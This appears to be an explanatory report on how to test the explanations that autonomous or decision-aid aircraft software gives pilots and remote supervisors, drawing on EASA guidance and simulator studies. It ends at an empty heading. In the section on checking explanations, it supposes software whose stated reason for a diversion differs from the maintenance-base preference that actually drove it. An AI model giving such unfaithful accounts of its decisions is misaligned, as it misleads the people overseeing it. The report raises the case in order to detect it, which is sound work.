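# Testing an autonomous aircraft's explanations with test pilots

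## What is being tested, and by whom

An autonomous aircraft carries software that can choose a course of action, such as a route, manoeuvre or diversion, and fly it without a pilot's commands. Simpler systems only recommend a course of action and leave the flying to the pilot. Either can also give an explanation, which is information about why it produced an output or took an action. To test an explanation, engineers present it to test pilots and other aviation experts, in a simulator or in the air, and find out what the experts understand from it and what they do next.

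Aviation has no standard test of this kind. A team that wants to run one has to put it together from flight test practice, human factors research (the study of how people work with machines) and regulators' texts, none of which was developed for exactly this purpose.

Suppose that a twin-engined cargo aircraft has a failing left engine. One airport is 12 nautical miles away, and another is 30 nautical miles away in the opposite direction. The software turns the aircraft toward the farther one and displays a line of text telling the supervising pilot that the nearer runway is wet and too short for a landing on one engine, while the farther runway is long and dry. The pilot has to decide whether to accept the diversion. Pilots learn to fly to the nearest suitable airport when an engine is failing, so her decision will probably depend on what "suitable" means here.

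She doesn't have long. At 180 knots, or three miles a minute, the nearer airport is four minutes away and the farther one ten. Each minute flown toward the farther airport adds a minute to the way back, so after three minutes both are seven minutes away and turning round no longer saves flying time. These figures are invented and ignore wind and the time a turn takes, but any diversion has a point like this after which an explanation comes too late to matter.

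### Who reads the explanation

A pilot on board has at most those three minutes, during which she also has to run the engine checklist and use the radio. Her advantage is that she can feel the vibration, look at the weather and read the other instruments.

*Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), recommends concise explanations when time is short. It also lists the time-critical situation among the cases where the explanation can wait until afterwards, because reading it in real time would not benefit the user. These recommendations are compatible if the choice between them depends on whether the pilot can still change the outcome. A pilot with three minutes has time for a sentence about runway length, but during a swerve to avoid another aircraft she has no time for an explanation, so it can follow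 once the danger has passed. EASA also counts what a pilot learned in training as "latent" explainability. If she already knows how the software weighs runway length against distance, she can work out much of the reason herself.

A remote supervisor sits on the ground and may be responsible for several aircraft. The supervisor has the same three minutes, but uses some of them to find out which aircraft has the problem and what it was doing before. The supervisor also can't feel the engine or see the weather from the cockpit. An explanation that serves the pilot on board well could therefore fail for the supervisor, because it leaves out the situation the pilot already knew about.

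An engineer or accident investigator reads about the diversion after the flight, can spend days or months on it, and needs far more detail. EASA wants the recorded data to let investigators reconstruct the sequence of the system's inputs and outputs and see where communication between the system and its user broke down. For an airborne system, this data should be stored in memory that survives a crash.

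One of the use cases in the concept paper is Boeing's experimental auto-taxi system. It gives the pilot its intent, goals and constraints in real time, and it keeps a more detailed log for maintenance staff.

*Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a survey by Kong, Xing and colleagues (2024), also separates ordinary users, who want simple explanations, from pilots and operators of advanced military systems, who want in-depth information specific to their sector. Developers form another class, as do regulators and insurers. These differences matter for testing because a chart of how much each input weighed in the decision may appeal to a developer but be useless to someone with three minutes to deal with a failing engine.

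### What counts as an explanation

EASA defines AI explainability as the capability to provide people with "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an AI application produces its results, in appropriate detail and at an appropriate time. An explanation is the particular piece of information that a person receives from the system, such as the line about the wet runway.

Operational explainability is the part of explainability that serves people who use the system in their work, such as flight crews, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers. EASA separates it from the explainability that developers, certification authorities and investigators need, because those groups want a very detailed view of the system's inner workings, while users want explanations that fit the operation. A trial with pilots tests operational explainability and can't replace the developers'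 own examination of the model.

An explanation can also be visual. A prototype landing aid in the same concept paper shows the pilot an enlarged picture of the runway with the corners the system has detected. The pilot can see at a glance whether the corners are in the right places, and if they are, the guidance based on them will be accurate.

Kong and colleagues also distinguish between the explainability of the model, the explanation drawn from it, and the interface that presents the explanation for a particular task. This distinction helps when a trial goes badly. If the pilot misreads the reason for the diversion, the method that extracted the reason from the model may have picked out the wrong factor, the wording may be poor, or the text may have appeared on a page of the display that she didn't have open. Her confusion looks much the same in each case, but the repairs are very different.

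### What a human can still do with it

An explanation's value depends on what its reader can still change. EASA sorts AI systems into three levels by how much authority the human user keeps, from assistance (Level 1) through human-AI teaming (Level 2) to advanced automation (Level 3). The last column below applies these levels to the failing engine.

| Level | What the system does | User's authority | Use of the explanation in the engine failure |
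|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers and analyses information | Full | The display shows distances, weather and runway lengths. There is no choice to explain. |
| 1B | Supports a decision | Full | The software suggests the farther airport. The pilot uses the reason to accept or reject it. |
| 2A | Carries out actions automatically under the user's direction | Full | The software turns the aircraft. The pilot uses the reason to decide whether to stop the turn. |
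| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision, sharing tasks with the user | Partial | The pilot can object to the reason, and the two can work out another plan. |
| 3A | Decides and acts by itself, with a human safeguard | Limited, upon alerting | A remote supervisor uses the reason to judge whether safety requires an override. |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None | Nobody reads the reason in flight. Engineers and investigators may read it later. |

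At Level 1A, EASA sees no need for explanations beyond what existing rules on cockpit design already require. That need starts at Level 1B, where EASA's own example is an assistant that proposes the best diversion, nearly the same case as the failing engine. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, has since added a Level 0 below Level 1A for systems that process information without dealing directly with a user and without any link to a decision.

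Level 3A looks like the hardest level at which to explain anything. At lower levels, the pilot follows the flight and already knows what led up to the explanation. The Level 3A supervisor does not oversee the flight continuously and learns of a problem through an alert, so they probably need more from the explanation than anyone else in the table and have the least time to question it.

### Where autonomous flight stands

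For aircraft that carry passengers, Level 3 was still being planned and tested in late 2026. CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes and aviation is starting to embrace it* (2026) describes a flight in a Cessna Caravan controlled by a system from the start-up Merlin Labs. The aircraft carried an "experimental" label, and a test pilot in the left seat said "Authorize" before it turned to a new course. Merlin has made hundreds of test flights as it seeks certification from the US Federal Aviation Administration, but the company stresses that passenger flights without pilots are far off. Remote supervision has reached the simulation stage. *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) reports an exercise in which one person on the ground oversaw three simulated aircraft on instrument routes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Researchers measured response times,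 delays, workload and situational awareness, though Ryan gives no results. Regulators are still at the drafting stage. EASA (2026) extended its concept paper to Level 3 in a proposed third issue and took comments on it until 12 August.

Most of the evidence on explanations therefore comes from decision aids, where a pilot receives advice and then acts. Applying it to aircraft that fly themselves is an extrapolation, which is fairly small for Level 2A, where a pilot still watches every action, but large for a supervisor with three aircraft.

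### Test pilots and line pilots

Test pilots are trained to evaluate aircraft using flight test techniques, which are set manoeuvres flown under planned conditions so that someone else can repeat them and compare the results. Line pilots, who fly ordinary operations, may have many more hours in the same type of aircraft but have not been trained to evaluate it.

In the failing-engine scenario, a test pilot would fly the diversion several times and change one thing at a time: the wind, the state of the runway, the minutes remaining, the wording on the display. Each planned condition, with its set-up, task and measures, is a test point. When she finds a fault, she writes a deficiency report, which records the fault, its operational consequence and how urgently it needs correction, so that an engineer can act on it. A line pilot might say that the message was confusing. The test pilot would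 report that the message gave the runway length the aircraft needed but left out the length available, that she spent forty seconds finding the second number on another page, and that a crew with three minutes left can't spare that time.

The same training makes test pilots poor stand-ins for the eventual user. They know they are in a test and expect something to go wrong. They are also good at working around bad equipment, so a message they decipher easily may confuse a tired crew on its fourth flight of the day. Tests with line pilots show how such a crew handles the message. EASA expects applicants to involve end-user representatives from planning through to certification, and Boeing's auto-taxi researchers consulted one, along with a human performance expert. One person can point out what the designers overlooked, but a team needs a larger, carefully selected group of line pilots to learn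 how often they will misread a message.

Nobody has yet spent years remotely supervising three autonomous aircraft on commercial routes, so there are no experienced supervisors to take the line pilot's role in trials. Trials have to use people from related jobs, such as airline pilots or drone operators, whose habits may differ from those of the people who eventually do the work.

### Liking, deciding and certifying

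Saying that pilots "accept" an explanation can mean that they like it, that it helps them decide, or that an authority may certify the aircraft, and each claim requires different evidence.

Liking is the easiest to measure, since a questionnaire is enough, and designers have good reason to care about it because pilots may well ignore an explanation they strongly dislike. *A User-Centered Ontology for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on human factors in aviation, proposes a way to specify the content of explanations to maximise their acceptability and usability. But suppose that builders lengthened the nearer runway last month and the software's database still holds the old length. The message on the display is as clear as before. The pilot likes it, and would say so on a questionnaire, but agrees with it and spends six extra minutes in the air on a failing engine for no reason.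 This is an unsafe acceptance, meaning that the pilot has accepted an unsound output.

An explanation is useful if it helps a pilot accept sound diversions and reject unsound ones, a pattern known as appropriate reliance. Sometimes it should make her trust the system less. EASA notes that an explanation warning of a malfunction won't improve the user's trust, and a message that the runway data are a year old would be useful if it prompted her to check them. To measure reliance, a trial has to include cases where the software is wrong. Otherwise, a pilot could get a perfect score by accepting every diversion without reading the explanations.

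An authority decides whether to certify an aircraft, and it considers the whole aircraft, including how it can fail and how severe the effects would be. Pilots' responses to an explanation are one piece of evidence among many, and no explanation will get an aircraft certified if it can't hold height on one engine. How much those responses count depends on what the pilot has to do. EASA says that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context, though its detailed specifications for trustworthy AI are still only proposed. If the safety case relies on the pilot to catch a bad diversion, her ability to do so from the explanation in three minutes is a safety question. If the aircraft stays safe however she interprets the explanation, a mediocre one may be tolerable.

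## What pilots need from an explanation

If a safety case relies on the pilot to catch a bad diversion, the team has to set an acceptance criterion before the trial that states what she must be able to do with the explanation. "The pilot should understand why the aircraft is diverting" is too vague, because two engineers could watch the same run and disagree about whether she met it. They would have much less room to disagree about "Within 30 seconds of the message appearing, the pilot says that the nearer runway is too short for a landing on one engine."

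Deciding on the wording early also keeps the team from accepting whatever the first few pilots managed as the standard. The numbers in the criteria below are invented, like those in the engine-failure case. A real team would work them out from its own aircraft and routes.

### The questions pilots ask

For *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, Zhang, Liu and Hußmann (2021) interviewed four pilots for about an hour and a half each about crew cooperation, automation and AI. Three were test pilots with a background in fighters, and the fourth had flown for an airline. They had 9,230 flying hours on average. One test pilot said that if the system's instruction differed from what he had planned to do, he would need to know why before he could either agree or overrule it.

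For the cargo pilot, then, the question is "Why not the nearer airport?" A message that only praises the farther one doesn't answer it.

In the same interviews, the pilots worried less about explanations than about whether an AI system could cope with a complicated flight at all, and about automation that saves work when the cockpit is quiet and adds work when it is busy. One pilot said that when he reads his instruments now, he checks whether the hydraulic pressure is in the green range, without considering whether 260 or 280 bar is correct. A pilot who works like this looks for departures from what she expects, so an explanation should probably begin with those. Four pilots discussing largely hypothetical systems can raise good questions, but they can't show how many other pilots would ask the same ones.

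A larger experiment gives some idea. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, put 32 professional pilots in a simulated Airbus A320 with a diversion aid on a tablet. Each pilot used one of four versions, so there were eight pilots to a version:

- The baseline version showed a table of nearby airports, with runway, weather, time and fuel, and only came up in an emergency.
- The recommendation version also marked up to three airports as the best options. Yellow and red highlights showed where an airport barely met a criterion or failed it.
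- The continuous version made no recommendations. It ran throughout the flight and highlighted possible problems at the airports around the aircraft.
- The combined version gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

The pilots dealt with an engine failure after leaving Geneva, a passenger's heart attack over the sea and the sudden closure of their destination. When they talked about the aid, 17 of the 32 wanted to know what its figures took into account, such as whether the time to an airport included the approach or whether the stopping margin allowed for the technical failure. Only three wondered why the aid had recommended a particular airport, and four wondered how it weighed the criteria. Zhang and colleagues concluded that pilots mostly ask how the information fits their own intention, and much less often how the AI works.

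These pilots used an aid but still flew the aircraft themselves. Pilots may well ask "why" more often when their aircraft has just turned by itself, though none of the studies in this report measured this.

Air traffic controllers, who face a similar choice between their own plan and a machine's, want explanations only on some occasions. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, asked eight licensed controllers about 11 possible reasons for wanting one. All eight needed an explanation to write a report, and seven needed one to justify a decision to a supervisor. They were less likely to want one when the advice matched their own assessment. A test team can therefore ask pilots where they would divert before showing them the system's choice. The explanation matters most in runs where the two differ, so the criteria should be strictest there.

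### EASA's objectives

EASA's 2024 concept paper contains ten objectives for operational explainability, numbered EXP-10 to EXP-19. They are addressed to the applicant, the company seeking approval for a system. For several of them, EASA adds an anticipated means of compliance, which is a way the applicant could show that it has met the objective. The paper is guidance and is not yet binding.

| Objective | Content | Criterion it supports |
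|---|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Characterise the need for an explanation of each output relevant to the user's task | Decides which outputs need criteria |
| EXP-11 | Present explanations in a clear and unambiguous form | Clarity |
| EXP-12 | Define explanations that the receiver can use to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate | Relevance |
| EXP-13 | Define the level of abstraction, taking into account the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the general trust in the system | Level of detail |
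| EXP-14 | Where the system can be customised, let the user set the level of abstraction | Level of detail |
| EXP-15 | Define when the explanation will be available, taking into account time pressure, the user's needs and the operational impact | Timing |
| EXP-16 | Let the user get an explanation, or more detail, on request | Timing and level of detail |
| EXP-17 | Ensure the validity of the explanation specified for each relevant output | Closest to faithfulness |
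| EXP-18 | Include in training and instructions the procedures for handling the results of monitoring | Uncertainty and limits |
| EXP-19 | Tell the user about unsafe operating conditions, so that the user can take corrective action in time | Limits, and ability to act |

The monitoring in EXP-18 covers the system's confidence in its output and its operational design domain, the range of conditions its designers built it for. EASA uses "level of abstraction" to mean the amount of detail.

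None of the ten objectives contains a threshold. EXP-15, for example, requires the applicant to define the timing but sets no limit, so even "within an hour" would comply. EASA could hardly set thresholds in a text that covers cockpits, control towers and maintenance hangars, but this leaves the applicant to turn each objective into a criterion that a pilot can mark as pass or fail. EXP-17 needs separate treatment, because a pilot in a simulator usually can't tell whether a clear and useful reason is also faithful, meaning that it states what actually determined the output.

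### Relevance to the decision

"The explanation should be relevant" is too vague a requirement for any explanation to fail. The means of compliance for EXP-12 lists what an explanation might contain: the goal of the action, the context in which the system was trained, the system's usual way of reasoning, the circumstances it considered, any trade-off it made between operational needs, cost and risk, and the sources of its data.

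Not all of that will fit in a line of text about an engine failure. One way to choose is to include only facts that, if they were different, would change where the pilot goes. This test would keep the length of the nearer runway and drop the hotels at the farther airport, although hotels might matter for a full airliner whose only problem is a closed destination.

Irrelevant facts make an explanation less useful, however well designers present them. Fennedy and colleagues describe an earlier European project that used three methods to explain take-off delay predictions to controllers. The controllers preferred one method but criticised all three because the factors in the explanations had little operational relevance.

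For the engine failure, a testable requirement is that the pilot, using only the message, names the fact that ruled out the nearer airport and says correctly whether the required runway length allows for the failed engine. The part about runway length comes from the pilots' question about the stopping margin. "Runway too short" would fail that part, while "Needs 1,900 metres on one engine in the wet, has 1,600" would probably pass.

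Runway length is an imperfect example because pilots may give it too much weight. *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014) describes an earlier trial of NASA's Emergency Landing Planner, software that recommends a route and runway to a crew in an emergency. Many pilots preferred long runways to short ones with better weather and winds. Those who chose a poorer diversion with a longer runway tended to crash fatally in the simulator.

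Pilots already prefer long runways, so they may accept a message about a long runway without taking in the reason. The team needs another test point where the farther runway is still longer but has a dangerous crosswind, and the software rightly picks the nearer airport. The explanation passes only if the pilot can name the crosswind as the reason.

### Timing

An explanation should arrive in good time, and EASA's guidance on EXP-15 helps to specify when. Information should come before an action that affects the conduct of the flight. In EASA's example, a system can lower the undercarriage, and the crew should know before it does so because the aircraft will perform differently afterwards. The crew should surely also know before the aircraft turns toward another airport.

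It is harder to decide when to start timing. Zhang and colleagues asked pilots to handle the engine failure near Geneva as they would in reality, and the pilots spent several minutes securing the engine before they opened the diversion aid. If the cargo pilot works in the same order, her three minutes will be over before she reads the message. A team that started timing when she looked at the message could record a quick, correct decision that came too late to be useful.

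A testable version is therefore: "The message appears before the turn begins. Within two minutes of the start of the turn, while also running the engine checklist, the pilot says whether she accepts the diversion." That leaves a minute to turn back. If pilots can't meet this requirement, the team might shorten the message or have the system wait for the pilot's consent before turning. The team might also conclude that nobody can review this decision in the time available, and then the safety case shouldn't depend on that review.

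Decision aids can save a lot of time. In the same engine failure, with a three-minute limit, pilots using the recommendation version decided 85 seconds sooner on average than those using the baseline table. The continuous version saved 99 seconds and the combined version saved 119. However, the 85-second saving was significant only at the 10% level, and the measured times excluded time spent on the engine.

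Some of the explaining can happen before anything fails. When the passenger fell ill over the sea, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, again significant only at the 10% level. Many had already decided they would go to Casablanca in an emergency, so the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots who saw the same recommendation without this preparation had to check it first. The benefit was weaker in the engine failure, because the aircraft had flown on while the pilots were busy and what they knew about their options was out of date. A cargo pilot who had noticed at cruising height that the nearer runway was wet and short would need very little explanation later, if the message used her current position.

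### Level of detail

A team can easily require explanations to be both concise and complete, although the two requirements conflict. EASA recognises this conflict in its guidance on EXP-13. A long explanation takes up the user's attention and slows them down in a crisis, while one that is too short doesn't help them understand what is going on.

Pilots complained of both too much information and too little. Of the 32 in the diversion study, 30 said they most valued having a lot of information in one place, but six found the amount overwhelming. One said that visibility of ten kilometres or more didn't need reporting. In the 2014 experiment, which used a slide-based mock-up of the Emergency Landing Planner, pilots asked for extra items such as the headwind component, the runway lighting and reports of braking action. They also asked for fewer clicks and a clearer display of the main reason.

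These requests are compatible if the first screen gives the reason and the rest is one step away, as EXP-16 would suggest. A testable version might read: "The first screen gives the chosen airport, the reason for rejecting the nearer one, and the figures behind that reason. The pilot states the reason after looking at the screen for no more than ten seconds in total, and reaches the weather and runway data for both airports with one action each." The limit is on total looking time because a pilot holding a checklist will read the message in glances.

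EASA also says that a user who trusts the system might accept a less detailed explanation, while one who doesn't might ask for more detail. This plausibly describes what people want, but it's a risky design rule. If the message gets shorter as the pilot's trust grows, she sees the least evidence when she is least inclined to look for errors. The figures that would expose a bad diversion should stay on the first screen however much she trusts the system.

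Adjustable detail (EXP-14) makes more work for the testers. If pilots can choose between a short and a long message, the short one has to pass the tests by itself, because some pilot will have it selected when an engine fails.

### Clarity

The means of compliance for EXP-11 has three parts that a trial can observe: the user perceives the explanation correctly, understands it in the context of the task, and can carry out the intended action. Asking pilots whether an explanation was easy to understand is less reliable, because a pilot who has misread a message will often say it was clear.

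In the 2014 experiment, the planner's messages called visibility "unsafe", but pilots wanted them to describe the weather as "at minimums". The minimums are the lowest cloud base and visibility in which a crew may fly a particular approach. The pilots' phrase therefore identifies the rule that applies, whereas "unsafe" left them to guess the basis for someone else's judgement.

Colour can mislead as badly as words. In the last scenario of the 2024 study, the aid put a red highlight on runways with braking action of "medium to good", which means slightly wet. Pilots with the plain table dismissed the wet runways in a few words or didn't mention them. Many who saw the red found it hard to ignore, even though they understood the highlight and considered the braking action not critical. One admitted that it had made him look more favourably at another airport.

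Spoken explanations have problems too. *Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design* by Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026) tested a prototype that carries out the checklist for an overheating engine when one of the two pilots is incapacitated. Four professional pilots tried it in a simulator with different combinations of a visual display, spoken narration and throttle levers that moved by themselves. They disliked the narration, mainly because it could overlap with other cockpit sounds, mask an important warning and delay urgent tasks. EASA suggests choosing how to present information based on which of the user's senses is already busy. For the cargo pilot, who is on the radio, that probably means text.

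A testable requirement for the engine failure is that a pilot who has never seen the message can read it once while the radio is in use and restate the reason in her own words without adding a hazard that isn't there. A pilot who said that the nearer airport was closed or that its runway was flooded would fail the test. The condition about added hazards is meant to check the red highlights. If "wet" appears in red and she reports that wet runways are unusable, the highlighting is misleading.

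### Uncertainty and limits

One pilot interviewed in 2021 said he could talk to a young co-pilot to set expectations, then asked about an AI system, "How does it tell how good it is?" Designers usually answer this question with a percentage.

The planner in the 2014 experiment might tell a pilot that she had a 34% chance of completing the approach and landing under current conditions. This was her chance of landing at the first attempt. The other 66% was not the chance of crashing, since most pilots who miss an approach climb away and try again. Ho and colleagues considered this distinction important enough to explain in training. A line pilot who trained eighteen months ago might not remember it, so a team that uses percentages should ask pilots during the trial what the other 66% stands for.

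Even a percentage that everyone understands reflects only the factors included in the calculation, and pilots may overlook the others. In one scenario in the 2024 study, a power cut had shut Hamburg, and the aid recommended Hanover, which was nearby and convenient. It did not account for the other aircraft that would also be diverting there. One of the eight pilots with the baseline table chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with six of the eight with recommendations, four of the eight with the continuous version and three of the eight with the combined version.

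Zhang and colleagues had told all the pilots beforehand that the AI considered only what was in the table, and had encouraged them to think beyond it. The warning was accurate and complete, but most of the pilots who saw recommendations still overlooked the traffic. A general statement of limits in a briefing or manual evidently does little to help pilots notice what a particular recommendation leaves out.

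The evidence for the warning about recommendations is stronger than the evidence for any remedy. Only the difference between one and six pilots was statistically significant (p = 0.02, one-sided test). The same test gives a p-value of about 0.16 for the difference between the recommendation version (six pilots) and the combined version (three), so the apparent benefit of continuous support could easily be chance.

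For the cargo aircraft, the gap is the age of the runway data. The software can't detect that its figure for the nearer runway is out of date, but it has the date of its database. A designer could meet the requirement "The explanation should convey uncertainty" with a small "87%" in the corner of the screen. A testable version is "When the runway data are more than six months old, the message shows their date next to the runway length, and the pilot asks air traffic control for the current length before she accepts the diversion."

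A pilot can act on a warning about old data only if she has learned how to respond to it, which is the sort of procedure EXP-18 calls for in training. The message shouldn't carry the warning on every flight, because pilots who see it every day will stop reading it.

### Whether the pilot can act on it

An explanation should give the pilot something to act on, which it can fail to do even if it is relevant, timely, short and clear, and states its limits accurately. "The explanation should be actionable" is a fair summary of this aim, but it doesn't specify what action the pilot should be able to take.

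The prototype that Saunders and colleagues tested displayed each item on the engine checklist and a countdown to the next one. The assistant waited five to ten seconds before acting, and the pilot could interrupt it during the countdown. The pilots wanted it to stick to the checklist and leave the larger decisions to them. They considered switching off an engine's master switch too significant to hand over entirely. The evidence is thin, because there were only four pilots and all of them had advised on the design, so they were partly judging their own ideas. Still, the countdown gave them a known period in which they could stop the assistant, which a statement of its reasons alone would not have done.

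EASA expects much the same of Level 2A systems. In its guidance for HF-04, one of its objectives on teamwork between humans and AI, it says the user should get feedback in time to double-check or veto a decision.

Pilots in the 2024 study could also edit the criteria behind the aid's recommendations, and a few did so when it left out the airport they favoured. Most of them got the aid to recommend their choice and took this as confirmation, which is a little worrying, since their own edits had produced the result. One pilot couldn't get the aid to recommend his choice, and that led him to reconsider.

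For the engine failure, a testable version is: "A pilot who doubts the runway length stops the turn or gets the current length within three minutes of the turn starting, without leaving the page that shows the message or receiving help from the test team." A better system might also let her enter the new length and see whether the aircraft still selects the farther airport.

Explanations for the remote supervisor of a Level 3A aircraft would need to be judged by a different criterion. The supervisor may have only a single override, and can't look out of the window to see how wet the runway is. An explanation that relies on them checking things they can't see would fail, even if a pilot on board would find it excellent. This is an inference from studies of pilots in cockpits, since no one has tested such explanations on working supervisors.

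### Whether more explanation helps

All of these criteria assume that a good explanation improves the pilot's decision. Researchers have been testing parts of that assumption for more than a decade, with mixed results.

In 2014, Ho and colleagues ran an early and fairly direct test of what pilots need from an explanation, for the US Air Force with NASA. They gave 12 commercial pilots six diversion problems on slides. One version showed only weather, runway and airport data. The "value" version added the percentage chance of a successful landing, and the "logic" version added both the percentage and short reasons, such as a crosswind too high for a safe landing. Pilots trusted the planner significantly more with the logic version than with the data alone, and all 12 preferred it. One said "it helped me catch something that I would have otherwise missed."

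That remark is the best argument for detailed explanations because it shows how a busy pilot who overlooks a crosswind can notice it by reading the reason on the screen. Pilots' safety ratings of the diversions also moved closer to the planner's own ratings as the explanations became more detailed. This second result is weaker than it looks, because the value and logic versions displayed the planner's rating on the same scale the pilots were using, and some pilots may have copied it.

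In three of the six problems, the pilots had information that the planner lacked, such as a passenger's medical emergency, so the option it ranked first was no longer the best. A pilot relying on the planner appropriately should have departed from its ranking. The correlation between the pilots' ranking and the planner's was 0.20 with data alone, 0.16 with the percentage and 0.42 with reasons. The rise wasn't statistically significant, and Ho and colleagues noted that differences between the scenarios could account for it. They also raised the possibility that the reasons were too convincing, which would mean that the explanations persuaded pilots to agree with a planner that hadn't accounted for the reason for the diversion.

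Two years later, *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, 2016) reported a second experiment with 12 pilots. Each sat at a ground station and had to divert six aircraft under time pressure, with help from a successor to the same planner. Of these studies, this one comes closest to the remote supervisor's situation, although the participants were airline pilots and had no crews in the air to consult. Trust again rose with the level of explanation, and pilots checked less. They looked up the weather reports or approach charts behind a recommendation 62% to 65% of the time when they saw no explanation, and 28% to 44% of the time when they saw the percentage, with or without reasons.

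The experiment can't settle whether pilots who skipped the check were complacent. The recommended diversion was always the best one available by the planner's own calculation, so they lost nothing by skipping it and saved time for the other five aircraft. The pilots also responded to danger. They looked for alternatives less than 40% of the time when the planner showed a low-risk diversion, and more than three-quarters of the time when it showed a risky one. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong recommendation presented with confidence.

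Adding written reasons to the percentage had no significant further effect on how much pilots checked. If this holds more widely, a reassuring number may discourage checking as much as a full explanation does, while giving the supervisor nothing to check against. The statistical test showed no significant increase in accepted recommendations when pilots saw more explanation, although the study's summary suggests there was one.

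*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) compared a tool that only displayed its solution to a conflict between aircraft with one that added a heatmap to explain it. Eleven experienced controllers and ten students took part. The heatmap reduced workload, measured from the brain's electrical activity, and made both groups more willing to use the tool.

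This result counts against the view that any explanation is a burden. But workload can fall because a controller understands the solution more quickly or because they have stopped examining it, and a brain recording doesn't distinguish between the two. The controllers' willingness to use the tool is a form of liking it. The result also differs from that of an earlier comparison of similar displays, by a team that shared an author with this one. According to Fennedy and colleagues, controllers in that comparison preferred the version with no explanation. The same review describes another European project in which varying the amount of explanation had no overall effect on controllers' acceptance, agreement or workload. Controllers also do a different job from pilots, in a quieter room, so none of these results transfers directly to a cockpit with a failing engine.

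In the 2024 diversion study, six of eight pilots overlooked the traffic at Hanover, which is often the most alarming evidence cited against explanations. The study shows that advice can narrow a pilot's thinking, but it doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, because no group saw recommendations without the coloured highlights that explained them. Of the experiments with pilots, only the one from 2014 varied both the explanation and the soundness of the advice, and it used a set of slides with 12 participants.

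More explanation usually raises trust, which is good only if the system deserves that trust in the case at hand. A reason that merely sounds competent can only encourage a pilot to accept the advice, so she also needs facts that she can check and that could give her grounds for rejecting it, such as a runway length with its date.

This suggests one more criterion, which is not among EASA's objectives: "When the diversion is wrong, pilots who see the explanation accept it no more often than pilots who see only the diversion." The team can test this by having two groups of pilots fly the case with the outdated runway length, one with the message and the other with only the name of the farther airport. If the message leads more pilots to fly on to the farther airport, the team should change or remove it, even if all the pilots say they liked having it.

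## Checking the explanation against what the system did

The message about the short runway claims that the nearer runway is too short for a landing on one engine, and that this is why the software turned toward the farther airport. A pilot can check the first claim against a chart, but she can only judge whether the second is plausible. Engineers have to find out whether the software turned for that reason, and they should do so before any pilot sees the message.

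Suppose the software actually favors airports with a company maintenance base, because most of the diversions it learned from ended at one. A separate program writes the message by looking for a fault in the rejected airport. On this flight the pilot would notice nothing wrong, because the nearer runway really is too short and she would have given the same reason herself. The problem would appear on a later flight, when the nearer runway is long enough and the software still flies past it. By then she will have read a dozen sensible messages and will believe that the software weighs runway length properly.

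The outdated database causes the opposite error, in which the message is faithful but the runway length is wrong. A pilot can catch that by calling air traffic control, but she can't catch the maintenance-base error from the cockpit, however good she is at testing aircraft. Checking first also has a practical benefit, because if engineers discover after the trial that the message is unfaithful and rewrite it, the pilots' results will apply only to the old message.

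### Rules and goals

Software that applies written rules can keep a log, called a trace, of the rules it used. If the trace shows that a rule about landing distance eliminated the nearer airport, the engineers know why the software didn't choose it.

But the trace of a large system is hard to read. Johnson (1994), in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, described a simulated fighter pilot that applied more than 6,000 rules in a typical run. He criticised explanations built from such traces because they contain too much detail about the program and too little about why its designers wrote the rules. Somebody therefore has to summarise the trace, and the summary can mislead without containing a false statement, for example by keeping the runway rule and leaving out the one about maintenance bases.

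A trace can also miss influences that nobody wrote down as rules. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot's assistant that compares position readings from different sensors and warns when one seems unreliable. Fixed rules require a warning for a dangerous error and forbid one for a normal error. For errors in between, the assistant learns numerical preferences from whether the pilot agreed with earlier warnings. A log that read "moderate error, warning issued" would leave out the pilot's earlier answers, which may have affected whether the assistant issued the warning. The researchers addressed this by displaying the learned preferences as a bar, with red sections for error levels that trigger a warning and green sections for those that don't.

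### Reward trees

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow from inputs to output. In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) built one for fast jets, whose pilots recognise good handling but can't always describe it.

The method starts with pairs of simulated flights. An evaluator picks the better flight in each pair, and an algorithm uses these choices to build a tree of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the aircraft is below a certain altitude. The answers lead to an end point, or leaf, which gives a score for that moment of the flight. The flying software is then trained through reinforcement learning, in which it learns to earn a high total score by using the tree's scores as rewards. The evaluator then compares the new flights it produces.

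Bewley and colleagues compared these trees with neural networks, which are usually more powerful but consist of thousands of numbers that nobody can interpret as reasons. The tasks were to follow another jet, to chase one that was flying erratically, and to approach a runway. They measured results against the gap in performance between software trained on the true scoring formula and software that flew at random. The typical tree fell short of the formula-trained software by 12% of that gap on the following task, 4% on the chase and 5% on the approach. The neural networks stayed within about 3% on all three.

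In return for that loss, the researchers could see what the software was rewarded for. The best tree for the chase had 17 leaves, and a trainee could follow its account of one flight. The score rose for about 16 seconds as the jet closed in, then collapsed when the jet dropped below the safe altitude. The researchers could trace that penalty to 49 comparisons, all of which had favoured the flight that stayed higher. They also found faults in the tree. It had no question about any distance below 43.3 units, although the formula rewarded a distance of 20 from the other jet, and one leaf gave a high score based on a single moment in one flight. A neural network might contain the same mistakes, but they would be much harder to find.

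The experiment has two limits that matter for cockpit use. The evaluator was a formula standing in for a pilot, so the results don't show that a tree can capture what real pilots prefer. The tree also explains only the scoring, while the software chose actions by also using five neural networks to predict what the aircraft would do over the next ten steps. If the jet pulled up too late because a prediction was wrong, the tree would still explain why high altitude is good, but it wouldn't reveal the error.

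### Shapley values

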